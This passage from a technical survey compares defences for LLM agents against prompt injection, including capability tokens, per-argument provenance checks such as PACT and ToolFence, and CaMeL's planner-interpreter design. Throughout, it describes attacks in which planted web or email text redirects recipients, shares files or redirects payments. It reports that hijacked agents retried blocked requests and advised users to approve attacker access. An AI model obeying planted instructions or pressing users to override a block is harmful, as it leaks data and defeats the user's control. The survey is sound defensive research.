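With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 45.63% to 5.09%. With the newer GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 33.23% to zero. When Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent with no attack present, AgentCap's agent completed 78.35% of the tasks and Progent's completed 68.04%. They attribute the gap to Progent's policies, which often allowed only values that the model had anticipated from the request. But the comparison favours AgentCap, because they wrote its policies using the benchmark's task descriptions, while Progent's were generated during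 the test.

In DelegateGuard, a trusted program called an adapter translates the user's authorisation into the first grant. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the adapter gets this wrong. With a correct grant, none of 45 attacks succeeded and all 45 ordinary tasks went through. Adding one external address to the grant as a convenience let 30 of the 45 attacks succeed. Leaving out the permission to transmit data blocked every ordinary task. The enforcement software was identical each time, so the usefulness of even perfect enforcement depends on how accurate the envelope is.

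### Passing authority between agents

CapScope's Derive rule is an example of attenuation, in which an agent passes on a grant no broader than the one it holds. AgentCap uses a different version. If a parent's token covers action *a* on resource *r*, with a budget of *b* calls, expiry time *e* and delegation depth *d*, the child's token must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The child can get fewer calls or less time, and the falling depth limits the chain's length, but the action and resource stay the same. An agent with a token for a whole folder therefore can't use this rule to give a helper access to only one file, as it could under CapScope's rule.

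DelegateGuard can restrict more parts of a grant. Each grant specifies a purpose, the labels of the data the agent may handle, the operations it may perform, the destinations (called sinks) it may send data to, and how much further it may delegate. When an agent delegates, the child grant can narrow any of these limits but cannot broaden them. Before each action, DelegateGuard also checks that nobody has revoked any grant further up the chain.

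This last check matters when work sits in a queue, because a user may cancel a task while a helper is waiting to start, and the helper may then send the data anyway. Tran-Truong and colleagues tried this five times, and also made five attempts to send the wrong data to an approved destination. A simple list of approved destinations let all ten attempts through, while DelegateGuard blocked them all.

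An agent's permissions can also end before its task does. *Lingering Authority* (2026) proposes giving coding agents permissions for a particular phase of their work and revoking them once the reason for granting them has passed.

*L3M* (2026) describes the extreme case of attenuation, a sub-agent with no permissions at all. The sub-agent reads a bug report and answers a question about it, and ordinary software reduces the answer to one of three words chosen in advance. The agent that can act receives only that word. A planted instruction may hijack the sub-agent, but it can only change which of the three words comes back, so it has at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of influence per report. This is excellent protection for sorting bug reports, but it is less help to Ana, who wants a summary, because nobody can write a short list of possible summaries before reading the page.

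### How much the envelope has to specify

Nik Kale's proposal in SC Media shows how much depends on including the arguments. He suggests a signed intent digest containing four fields:

```
{ intent_hash, operation, session_id, signature }
```

When the user makes a request, the software that runs the agent, not the model, creates an intent hash, which is a signed fingerprint of the request and the declared operation. The hash accompanies every tool call, and the tool checks that it is present, that its signature is valid, and that the declared operation matches the one the tool is about to perform.

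Suppose the digest for Ana's email declares the operation "send email". In variant A, the file-sharing tool rejects the call because the declared operation doesn't match. In variant B, the signature is valid and the operation matches, so the mail tool sends the email to the wrong person. The fingerprint of Ana's request doesn't help, because the tool can't recover her words from it, and she never gave an address anyway.

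| What the check covers | Variant A: share a folder | Variant B: different recipient | Variant C: unwanted contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |
| Operation and recipient | Refused | Refused | Accepted |

Adding the recipient to the signed fields would fix variant B, as long as the address doesn't come from the page. The same condition applies to a narrow OAuth grant.

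Hossen used browser agents on a mock website to test how much a detail missing from the envelope matters. In the main scenario, a two-sentence note on a page leads the agent to a consent screen, where it approves an outside program's access to the user's account. In one variation, the user's task authorised access to an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the consent screen was for Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong account in all five runs. Hossen's check blocked every request because the envelope named the account, but an envelope naming only the outside program would have allowed them. GPT-5.5 identified the mismatch in all eight of its runs and didn't approve access.

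Numbers need the same care. Zhu and Wang give the example of a user who asks for a new record with an amount of 23.50. Their certificate includes the amount, so the software rejects a call with 2350 instead. If the certificate only permitted the agent to create records, the software would accept that call.

### Why the check sits outside the model

Hossen compared enforcing the envelope in software with writing it into the model's instructions, which needs no extra software. He instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task, not text on web pages, could authorise an approval. The attack succeeded in seven of ten runs with this instruction and in all ten without it.

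The attack succeeded in only one of ten runs with the same instruction on another version of the test pages, which marked the planted note as untrusted and used standard consent wording. A developer who tested only that version could reasonably have concluded that the instruction worked.

Hossen then moved the rule into the service that receives the approval. In all 70 attack runs, the agent still sent the request, but the service refused it. When the user's task named the action, all 73 runs succeeded.

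An instruction is text in the same context as the planted note, whereas the service checks the agent's request against a stored envelope that the page can't change. Hossen's perfect score shows that this enforcement works when the envelope is right. His software always had the right envelope because it recognised the wording of the test's own tasks, so the score doesn't show that it could write one for an arbitrary task.

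A refusal doesn't bring a hijacked agent back to its task either. Hossen's agents often retried, making 103 requests in 70 runs. In 49 of the 53 blocked runs with a consent screen, the agent's final answer advised the user to approve the access. A user who followed this advice would give the attacker the access that the service had refused.

AgentCap cuts an agent's trust score by 30% at each refusal. The score starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.56, 0.392 and then 0.274, at which point the agent loses all its capabilities. This stops the agent from repeatedly probing for gaps, but an attacker who only wanted to disrupt Ana's work could presumably plant text that provokes three refusals.

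The check can run in several places outside the model. CapScope puts it in the host program, AgentCap in a gateway in front of the tools, and Hossen in the service itself. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the agent writes its actions in the programming language Scala, and the compiler rejects code that uses a capability the agent doesn't have.

Every call has to pass through the check, wherever it runs. Progent can run as a separate program between an agent and its tools, so the user doesn't have to change the agent's code, but Shi and colleagues warn that this setup misses tools built into the agent. A check in the service catches every request that reaches the service, however it was sent. However, the service has to be able to identify sessions driven by an agent and receive the envelope in a way that the web pages the agent visits can't interfere with, and Ana's mail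 provider may not support either.

### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

One objection to envelopes is that people use agents for jobs they can't describe in detail. A developer who knew exactly which files a repair would touch might already have done most of the work.

CapScope's experiment provides some evidence for this. In two of its seven failed repairs, the preflight prediction had left out permission to edit the source code, so the patcher couldn't fix the bug. The other five failures had different causes. In two, the runner worked out the correct edit, but the orchestrator never passed it to an agent that could make it. In three, the tests passed but the session ran out of time. Two such failures in 75 is a low rate, but these were tiny projects with a single bug each, and Bouras and colleagues expect that larger jobs may produce more omissions.

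Shi and colleagues describe a harder case. A user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the agent needs permission only to find that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent now needs to read the mailbox and post to Slack. One of the messages in the mailbox contains a planted instruction to forward everything to a stranger. Alice's tasks and the attacker's both arrive as email text, and an envelope fixed at the start would block them all.

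Sometimes the missing detail is a single value. In a test from *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), the user asks an agent to send $100 to a supermarket using the correct account number, which appears only on an untrusted page. The protected agent fails the task. The unprotected agent completes it, but it would have used whatever number was on the page, so it succeeds only if nobody has tampered with that number.

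Some vague requests are therefore unsafe however good the software is. One of Hossen's tasks was to complete any pending setup steps listed in a guide, which lets whoever wrote the guide decide what the agent does. His software gives this request an empty envelope, so the service refuses to register any address from the guide, even a legitimate one. The user has to repeat the request with the address in it, which is annoying but gives them back the decision.

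Envelopes can also grow in stages. Zhu and Wang consider a request to find duplicate records, show them to the user, and delete the one she picks. Their system first issues a certificate for reading and summarising, and issues another for deletion only after she has chosen a record. CapScope can also add a capability with the user's approval, though Bouras and colleagues switched this feature off for their experiment. Had it been on, the two repairs that lacked a permission might have succeeded.

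Whether these limits make an agent more or less successful depends on how success is counted. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, tested a system from their employer, the data company Redpanda. The data owner sets the maximum access, and the agent's developer can only narrow it. The system also removes protected information from what the agent reads. In the main comparison, the share of runs with a forbidden action or an exposure of protected data fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share in which the agent did what the user asked also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. The share of runs that were both useful and safe was 21.8 percentage points higher with the system.

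An imperfect envelope can still be useful. Even if Ana can't list everyone the agent might need to email, she can rule out payments and file sharing for the afternoon.

### Permitted values and who chose them

An envelope that limits only operations and destinations can't distinguish a harmless message from one containing a secret. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove this for any system that ignores the contents and size of what an agent sends. If such a system permits the harmless message, it also permits one containing a secret with the same sender, purpose, operation, labels and destination. In a test of DelegateGuard on complete tasks with a hijacked model, nine of 45 attacks still leaked data, all through public comments that the agent was supposed to write on code.

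Even when an envelope restricts an argument, an injection can influence which of the allowed values the agent chooses. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to send the summary to whoever in the purchasing team handles this supplier. She doesn't know the name, so the envelope allows email to all six people in the team. The assistant is supposed to find the right person in the company directory. Instead, a sentence planted in the supplier's page directs the assistant to email a different member of the team, who approves invoices and has no reason to be suspicious of them.

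The address is one of the six, so the call is within the envelope. The call would be identical if the directory had listed that colleague as the right person. The envelope determines which addresses the assistant may use for this task, but it does not record whether the address in this call came from the directory or the supplier's page.

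## Argument guards: checking the values in each call

In variant B, Ana's errand needs the mail tool, and only the recipient is wrong. An envelope that permits only her manager's address blocks the misdirected email. If the envelope permits all six people in the purchasing team, planted text can still steer the assistant to the wrong team member.

An argument guard checks each value in a tool call before the call runs. It tests whether the value is permitted and whether it came from a source allowed to set it. A value can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the permitted recipients are the six members of the purchasing team, and only Ana and the company directory are allowed to supply an address.

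| Address in the call | Permitted value | Entitled source |
|---|---|---|
| The right colleague, from the directory | Yes | Yes |
| The colleague who approves invoices, from the supplier's page | Yes | No |
| An outside consultant, typed by Ana | No | Yes |
| A stranger, from the supplier's page | No | No |

A list of permitted values catches the addresses of the consultant and the stranger, but not that of the colleague who approves invoices. To catch that case, software needs a record of the sources the address came from, called its provenance. It also needs a rule for which arguments the page may fill, because the body of Ana's email is supposed to come from the page.

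### Roles and trust levels in PACT

In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe PACT, a program that checks the provenance of each argument separately. They argue that untrusted text becomes dangerous when it sets an authority-bearing argument, one that determines where or on what the agent uses its authority. Examples include a recipient, a file path and a shell command.

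PACT gives each tool a contract that assigns every argument one of six roles. The role determines how trustworthy the argument's value has to be.

| Role | Typical arguments | Minimum trust by default |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipient, web address, file path, account | USER |
| Command | Shell command, query that changes data | TRUSTED or USER, depending on the tool |
| Credential | Password, access token, key | TRUSTED |
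| Content | Message body, summary, report | EXTERNAL |
| Selector | Identifier, filter | Depends on the tool |
| Control | Settings such as "overwrite" | A cautious default |

The trust levels form a fixed order:

TRUSTED > USER > TOOL_OUTPUT > EXTERNAL

TRUSTED covers constants set by the software that runs the agent, and USER covers what the user typed. TOOL_OUTPUT covers structured results from internal tools, and EXTERNAL covers web pages, emails, retrieved files and data from outside services.

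Every value *v* carries a tag with three parts: the set of sources behind it, *O(v)*; its trust level, *τ(v)*; and a set of obligations, *B(v)*, which are checks that somebody still has to carry out. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

When two values are combined, the result keeps all their sources and obligations and takes the lower of the two trust levels, so ordinary processing can lower a value's trust but never raise it. For example, if the assistant combines a phrase of Ana's with a sentence from the supplier's page, the new text counts as EXTERNAL and has both as sources.

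Just before a tool runs, PACT tests each argument against the contract. For argument *i*, the contract sets a minimum trust level *mᵢ*, a set of forbidden sources *Fᵢ* and a set of required obligations *Rᵢ*. The call runs only if all three of these conditions hold for every argument:

1. τ(vᵢ) ≥ mᵢ
2. O(vᵢ) ∩ Fᵢ = ∅
3. Somebody has met every obligation in B(vᵢ) ∪ Rᵢ.

None of these conditions depends on whether the text looks malicious, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the planted instruction as long as the tags are right.

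### Ana's email, and an address kept in a note

Suppose Ana types her manager's address into the request. The recipient then has the tag ⟨{Ana}, USER, ∅⟩, which meets the minimum for a target. The body has the supplier's page among its sources and counts as EXTERNAL, which is enough for content, so PACT allows the email.

In variant B, the recipient comes from the page, so its trust level is EXTERNAL and PACT blocks the call. Variant C passes because the address is still Ana's and the page is allowed to influence the body. Fan and colleagues say that PACT's guarantee does not cover harmful text inside a permitted content argument, or attacks in which the model picks a dangerous tool and fills it with trusted values. PACT would stop variant A, but only because the outside address comes from the page. It might not stop the assistant from deleting a file that Ana had mentioned herself.

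In the original errand, however, Ana wrote only "my manager". The assistant gets the address from the company directory, so the address counts as TOOL_OUTPUT, one level below what a target needs. PACT's default contract would therefore block a legitimate email.

PACT allows an exception when a trusted procedure issues a certificate. A certificate waives one failed condition, applies only to the roles it lists and caps the value's trust level. The original sources stay on record. Ana's company could let its directory lookup certify addresses for use as recipients but not as payment accounts. The company could also write a looser contract for the mail tool that sets TOOL_OUTPUT as the minimum trust level for recipients and forbids web pages as sources.

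Under the looser contract, the value's history matters. Suppose planted text leads the assistant to save an attacker's address in Ana's notes and read it back later. The notes tool is internal, so a guard that considers only the latest step labels the address TOOL_OUTPUT and accepts it. PACT's record of the address is longer:

O(v) = {supplier's page, Ana's notes}

This set overlaps with the forbidden sources, so PACT blocks the email even if reading the note has reset the trust level to TOOL_OUTPUT. The manager's address does not derive from any web page, so PACT allows it. When Fan and colleagues removed this tracking across steps in a controlled test, ordinary tasks were unaffected, but the share of attacks blocked fell from 100% to 80%.

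The record has to last as long as the note. If the notes app stores plain text and the host program discards its tags at the end of the session, the assistant won't be able to connect the address with the supplier's page next month.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses a graph for the same purpose, with an arrow for each value that passes from one call into an argument of another. It treats any source it can't identify as hostile. It also counts the longest unbroken run of untrusted retrievals behind an argument, stopping at the first trusted tool. If the notes tool is on the trusted list, the count for the attacker's address is therefore zero, whereas PACT would still include the page in its set of sources.

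### The separation theorem

Fan and colleagues prove that one common type of guard, which they call a flat monitor, can't handle Ana's errand. A flat monitor labels each tool as sensitive or not, and blocks a call to a sensitive tool if any argument, no matter which one, is below a fixed trust level.

Consider two calls to the mail tool:

- *W*: the recipient comes from Ana and the body comes from the supplier's page.
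- *A*: the recipient and the body both come from the supplier's page.

*W* is the errand Ana wanted, and *A* is variant B. Both calls use the same tool, and the lowest trust level among the arguments in each is EXTERNAL. A flat monitor's verdict depends only on the tool and that lowest level, so it must either block both calls, which stops Ana's email from being sent, or allow both, which lets the attacker choose the recipient.

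A contract with roles can separate *W* from *A* by requiring the role USER for the recipient and EXTERNAL for the body. *W* meets both requirements, but *A* fails the one for the recipient.

The theorem covers only monitors that ignore the values in a call. An allowlist containing only the manager's address would allow *W* and refuse *A* without any record of provenance, and CapScope's predicates can express such a list. So the theorem is a good argument against blocking every call that untrusted text has influenced, but not against well-written envelopes.

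Lists still can't separate two calls that contain the same purchasing colleague's address from different sources.

### How strong the evidence is

Fan and colleagues first tested PACT on 17 small scenarios, with correct provenance tags supplied. The results correspond to nine ordinary calls and eight attacks, all of which PACT handled correctly. The researchers compared PACT with two earlier systems, FIDES, which attaches trust labels to data, and CaMeL, which keeps the planning model away from untrusted text.

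| Guard | Ordinary calls allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | 6 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| CaMeL | 3 of 9 | 8 of 8 |
| PACT | 9 of 9 | 8 of 8 |

The scenarios were built around the distinction PACT makes, so a perfect score with perfect tags shows little more than that the software applies its rule as intended. The comparison with rival systems is weaker still, because the test used simplified reimplementations of them. Fan and colleagues treat CaMeL as judging whole calls, but *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes it as attaching provenance tags to individual values. If *ToolFence* is right, the version tested may have been cruder than the original.

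The more realistic test used AgentDojo with automatically generated tags and contracts. The benchmark supplied 97 ordinary tasks and 27 injection tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed with no defence | With CaMeL | With PACT | Injections resisted with no defence | With PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 26 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 26 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
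| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 24 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% | 24 of 27 | 26 or 27 of 27 |
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% | 25 of 27 | 26 or 27 of 27 |

The improvement in security from 88.9% to 100% is a difference of three tasks out of 27. On Qwen-max and Qwen2.5-72B, PACT's advantage over no defence is one task. Even if the 27 tasks were a random sample, a guard that fails on 10% of such tasks would have about a 6% chance of a perfect score.

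The last column has two possible values for Qwen-plus and Qwen-turbo because the May 2026 version of the paper is inconsistent. With PACT, both models have 96.3% security in the text but 100% in the main results table, a difference of one injection task. A separate table also lists 96.3% for a run whose utility matches Qwen-turbo's, so the lower figure is probably right for at least that model.

The results for ordinary tasks are more informative. On the first three models in the table, which Fan and colleagues call the strongest, PACT completed 8, 13 and 15 more tasks than CaMeL, but 8, 4 and 13 fewer than the same models with no defence. (It isn't clear what makes these three the strongest, since Qwen-plus completed more tasks than any of them when undefended.)

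A good AgentDojo score is also limited evidence that a guard stops variant B. Li and colleagues found that in 524 of the benchmark's 629 pairings of a user's task with an attack, the attack needs a tool that the task doesn't, as in variant A. Only 85 reuse the task's own tools and change an argument, as in variant B, and the other 20 fit neither description. A guard that never checked arguments could therefore do well on most of the benchmark.

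PACT also has some support from tests outside AgentDojo. In a week-long trial with 280 calls, it blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 ordinary calls. It did worse on Agent-SafetyBench, where it blocked 74.7% of the unsafe cases and allowed 39.3% of the safe ones. That benchmark includes misinformation and harmful actions on web pages, and much of this material has little to do with who supplied an argument.

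### Where the labels come from

A person or a program has to assign the roles and provenance tags. PACT's software assigns roles mainly from the tool's description and argument names. An argument called "recipient" becomes a target, and one called "summary" becomes content. On 20 real MCP tools, it assigned the right role 87.1% of the time.

Provenance is harder because the model produces each value as fresh text, with no record of where it came from. PACT's software first checks whether a value exactly matches something the user typed or a trusted constant, then whether it exactly matches something in earlier tool results, and then whether it is a simple transformation of a known value. If the origin is still unclear, the software gives the value a low trust level when the argument is authority-bearing and lets a language model decide otherwise. This process was right 77.4% of the time.

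If errors in the two labels were independent, both would be right for about 67% of arguments (0.871 × 0.774). Many errors only make the software too strict, so the remaining 33% isn't the share of attacks that would succeed. If the software mistakes content for a target, the agent may be unable to send an ordinary summary, but no attacker benefits. An attacker can benefit when the software mistakes a target for content, because the supplier's page can then set the recipient.

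Fan and colleagues measured this difference by deliberately introducing errors. When they assigned half of all roles at random, with some additional policies still in force, PACT's security fell to 88% and its utility to 72%. When they labelled every target as content, security fell to 40%. A consistent mistake about one kind of argument can therefore do more damage than many scattered ones. Fan and colleagues consider trusting a tool's output too much the most important remaining error, because it makes an attacker's value look acceptable before the check begins.

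Exact matching also fails when the model changes a value. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matches arguments against earlier values and also searches for known re-encodings of protected data, such as credentials. The search can miss a paraphrase, a translation or a value split into pieces. When the argument is a recipient, such a miss is fairly safe under PACT's low default, which blocks any address that matches nothing. However, this also blocks addresses that a user's agent has legitimately put together from parts.

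### An account number from the right bill

PACT uses the same trust order for every task. This is awkward when the user wants a document to supply an authority-bearing value.

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to pay $100 to the account on a bill. The bill is a retrieved file, so its account number is EXTERNAL by default, but a payment account must be at least USER. PACT would block the payment unless the company had arranged a certificate for it. If the company instead lowered the minimum to EXTERNAL, the account number could come from any web page or email.

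ToolFence handles this case by deciding separately for each task which source may fill which argument. As in CapScope, a separate model call writes a set of capabilities before the agent reads any untrusted text, and ordinary software enforces them. Each capability specifies a tool, the number of times the agent may use it, and a binding for each argument:

- An attested argument must equal a value in the request or in a trusted record fixed beforehand.
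- A derived argument must appear in the output of a source that the capability names.
- A free argument can take any value the agent chooses, because it carries no authority.

Ana's payment would get a capability like this:

```
tool:       send_money
amount:     attested, 100
recipient:  derived from the bill Ana named
uses:       1
```

The assistant reads the bill and proposes a payment of $100 to the account on it. ToolFence allows the call because the amount matches the request, the account appears in the bill, and no payment has gone out yet. If the assistant follows an email in Ana's mailbox and tries to pay a different account, the tool and the amount are the same, but ToolFence refuses the call because the account isn't in the bill. It would also refuse a second payment to the right account. If the assistant tries to pay before opening the bill, ToolFence refuses that call too, because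 it has nothing to compare the account with.

If the first set of capabilities leaves out a step that the task turns out to need, an isolated model reviews the agent's proposal and can add a capability. When Li and colleagues turned this review off in one test, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was lower than with no defence.

The same test, which used Llama 3.3 70B and attacks through tool results and stored memory, gives an idea of how much checking arguments adds. Attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time against the undefended agent, 24.0% with ToolFence but without its argument bindings, and 5.1% with the bindings included. Limits on tools, stages and numbers of uses therefore accounted for roughly half of the reduction.

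On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. In a sample of 200 runs, the agent with ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as the undefended agent.

It was much less effective against AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, where it reduced the attack success rate from 76.3% to 29.4% on Qwen3-max. These attacks spread their instructions over several search results, emails or calendar entries, so that the harmful action looks like a necessary part of the job. Li and colleagues found that the reviewing model may then approve a capability that is too broad, so the argument check uses permissions that the attacker has influenced.

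### Trusted sources and values nobody asked for

Even a perfect provenance tag records only where a value came from. Suppose the supplier's page contains no address but includes an instruction to contact whoever approves invoices. The assistant gets a genuine address from the company directory. The directory is allowed to supply addresses, and the colleague is on the permitted list, so the email passes both tests in the opening table even though the instruction on the page determined who would receive it.

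This sort of mistake can happen without an attacker. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) consider a user who asks an agent to send a summary to her manager. The agent picks the legal team's address from the directory instead. They call such a value "trusted-but-unauthorized" and list outdated directories, old email threads and documents planted by insiders as likely causes.

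Their system, IntentFlow, adds a comparison with the user's request. A value *v* for an authority-bearing argument is safe only if

the user's intent authorises v, and v's provenance is allowed for that role

IntentFlow uses a language model to turn the user's request into an intent contract, which lists the action and the expected recipient, path or other details. A hand-maintained directory maps phrases such as "my manager" to addresses. If the request names the manager but the agent proposes the legal team's address, IntentFlow blocks the call because the addresses don't match, even though both come from the same company directory.

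Ameur and colleagues tested IntentFlow on 50 attacks that used wrong values from trusted documents. A check on provenance alone let all 50 through, as it was bound to, because every document was trusted. IntentFlow blocked all 50 attacks and none of the 50 ordinary tasks. However, the benchmark gave IntentFlow correct intent contracts, so the test didn't measure how well a model can work out what a user wants.

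In the main test of 200 attacks, success fell from 50.5% with provenance alone to 12.0% with IntentFlow. None of the 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments succeeded. The 24 successful attacks all changed content, such as an email's subject or a calendar event's description.

In this test, a check that used only the intent contract, without provenance, blocked every attack on recipients, participants, paths and endpoints (the addresses of the services a call goes to). If the contract already specifies the right recipient, the check has little need to trace where the agent found a wrong one. Provenance is most useful when the request leaves the value open, which is also when a correct contract is hardest to write.

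The results also depend on the roles being correct, and in this test the tools came with a table of them. When Ameur and colleagues had software infer the roles of 150 arguments from six outside products, it missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones. A missed argument skips the strict check. If the same share applied to the 134 attacks in the main test, about 35 would have skipped that check. If all of those had succeeded, the overall success rate could have risen from 12% to nearly 30%. This estimate is rough because the tools were different, but it is a better guide to a deployment where software infers the roles than the main test's zero out of 134.

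IntentFlow has another gap because it takes a reasonable shortcut, accepting any value the user wrote in the request without establishing what it was for. If Ana asks the assistant to read budget.xlsx and save a summary in summary.txt, planted text could lead the assistant to write the summary over budget.xlsx instead. IntentFlow would accept that path because it appears in her request.

The contracts in *APEX* partly close this gap by also specifying how each argument may get its value. For the purchasing team, a contract could require the address that the directory lists for this supplier. When the assistant proposes a recipient, the software uses the recorded directory response to work out which address the contract permits. The contract doesn't permit the address of the colleague who approves invoices, even though it is genuine. Some relations, such as "someone who knows the supplier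 well", are too loose for the software to resolve, so a model has to choose among the remaining candidates. *APEX* assumes in its security proof that the model chooses correctly.

### Database queries and other mixed arguments

These guards work best when each argument controls one thing, as in an email tool where the recipient argument sets where the message goes and the body argument sets what it contains. But many tools have arguments that control several things at once.

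Fan and colleagues give the example of an argument called "query", which may be harmless text in a search tool but a command that deletes records in a database tool. PACT therefore looks at the particular tool to determine the argument's role, and requires high trust if the query can change data. They admit that this caution can block legitimate work.

A query can also mix authority with content in a single string. Suppose Ana asks for the total of a supplier's invoices, and the assistant writes this:

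```
SELECT total FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'Northgate'
```

The supplier's name could reasonably come from the web page, but the operation (SELECT, which only reads) and the table (invoices) should not. PACT has one tag for the whole string, and its merge rule keeps the lowest trust level, so the name makes the entire query EXTERNAL. PACT then either treats the query as a command and blocks a legitimate request, or treats it as content and lets planted text determine which table the query uses.

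IntentFlow parses the query instead of relying on one label. It refuses queries that change data or the database's structure, chain several statements together, or use UNION to add the results of a second search. It blocked all 34 database attacks in its main test, while a version without this parsing let 24 through. These rules alone don't stop a plain SELECT on the salaries table, so the guard also has to know which tables the task needs.

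A developer can often avoid the problem by redesigning the tool. If a tool called get_invoice_total takes only the supplier's name as an argument, the agent can't choose which table to query. This is the same idea as the parameterised queries that David C contrasts with prompts. The drawback is that the model can no longer write its own queries.

Web addresses cause a similar problem. PACT's rules classify an address to open as a target, which needs at least USER. A link found on a web page is only EXTERNAL, so the default contract would stop an agent from following it. This protects well against addresses with stolen data attached, but an assistant that can't follow links is not much use for research.

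Asking the user can resolve some of these cases. In a test of 30 ordinary requests to network endpoints, IntentFlow allowed 14, because it couldn't match the rest to a known address. With a confirmation step for the unclear cases, it allowed 28. Ameur and colleagues simulated a user who always answered correctly, so results would be worse with a tired user.

### When the named source is wrong

The email with a different account number can't redirect Ana's payment, because that number isn't in the bill. But if someone altered the account number in the bill before the assistant opened it, the number still comes from the source Ana named, and ToolFence allows the payment.

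A stricter trust level wouldn't fix this. The assistant can't make the payment unless the contract accepts the bill's account field, and the contract then accepts whatever that field contains. *APEX* also places such cases outside its guarantee, because the user has authorised both the action and the attacker-controlled information it uses.

The attacker's value can even come from the user. In a separate test, Li and colleagues gave ToolFence's monitor 285 unauthorised calls, and it accepted five. All five came from one AgentDojo task in which the user's own request gives the attacker's account as that of a new landlord. If an attacker persuades Ana to type the wrong account number, that number gets the USER level, and no record of provenance can show that she was deceived.

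Checking such a value takes a second source that the attacker doesn't control. As accounts departments have long done, the company could compare the account number on the bill with the one it paid last time and, if they differ, call the supplier using a phone number from its own files instead of the one on the bill. A guard can block the payment unless the account numbers match, but someone will still need to call before the first payment to a new supplier.

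## Harm through permitted calls, and what limits it

In variant C, Ana's assistant emails the right person, but the contents are wrong. Capability envelopes and argument guards both allow this, because the tool and the address are correct and the supplier's page is supposed to influence the email's body.

The wrong contents might be a passage from Ana's private notes or a false claim about the supplier's bank details. Software can sometimes keep private text out of an email by tracking which data went into it. Tracking doesn't stop the false claim, because it may contain only data her manager is allowed to see.

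Permitted calls can do harm in other ways too. Several small payments can add up to a sum nobody would have approved. A permitted command can also have side effects that no check on tool calls detects. For example, running a project's tests runs whatever code its contributors put in them. Finally, the policy itself can be wrong, in which case even perfect enforcement allows harmful calls.

### Labels that follow the data

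Information-flow control attaches labels to data and updates the labels as software copies and combines the data. A confidentiality label records who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which data is either public or secret and either trusted or untrusted.

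Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also use a finer confidentiality label that lists the permitted readers. When software combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The software sends an email only if every recipient may read all the sources its body draws on. If only Ana may read her notes, while anyone may read the supplier's page, the software won't send her manager an email that draws on both. It will send the manager a summary of the page alone. But if the company's settings let the manager read Ana's notes, this check won't stop the assistant from including them.

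A policy based on integrity labels can't require the whole email to be trusted, for the same reason that PACT needs a separate rule for each argument. A practical policy requires the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted, but not the body, so the false claim about bank details gets through in the body.

If an ordinary agent had one untrusted page in its context, every later call would count as untrusted. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. Willison proposed this idea in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern.

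### CaMeL: a program written before the page is opened

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of Google DeepMind's CaMeL. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. A quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text and returns an answer, which the interpreter stores in a variable.

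For Ana's errand, the program might look like this (the function names are invented):

```
page    = fetch_page("supplier-site")
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise this page", page)
manager = find_manager("ana")
send_email(to=manager, body=summary)
```

Text planted in the page can change the summary, but it can't add a file-sharing call, because the program is complete before the interpreter fetches the page. It also can't change the recipient, which comes from the directory, or expose Ana's private notes, which the quarantined model never receives.

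Fixing the program in advance isn't always enough. If Ana had asked the assistant to write to the contact address on the page, the program would be correct, but an attacker who could edit the page could still choose the recipient. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

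*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The proof covers which actions the agent takes and where data goes, but not whether a summary is true.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to teams of agents, describes the performance loss as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The loss was much larger in Fan and colleagues' comparison with PACT, perhaps because some of the models they used were poor at writing the programs.

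The design also doesn't suit open-ended requests, such as carrying out the tasks in Alice's email, because the privileged model can't write the full program until somebody has read the email.

### FIDES: hiding untrusted text one step at a time

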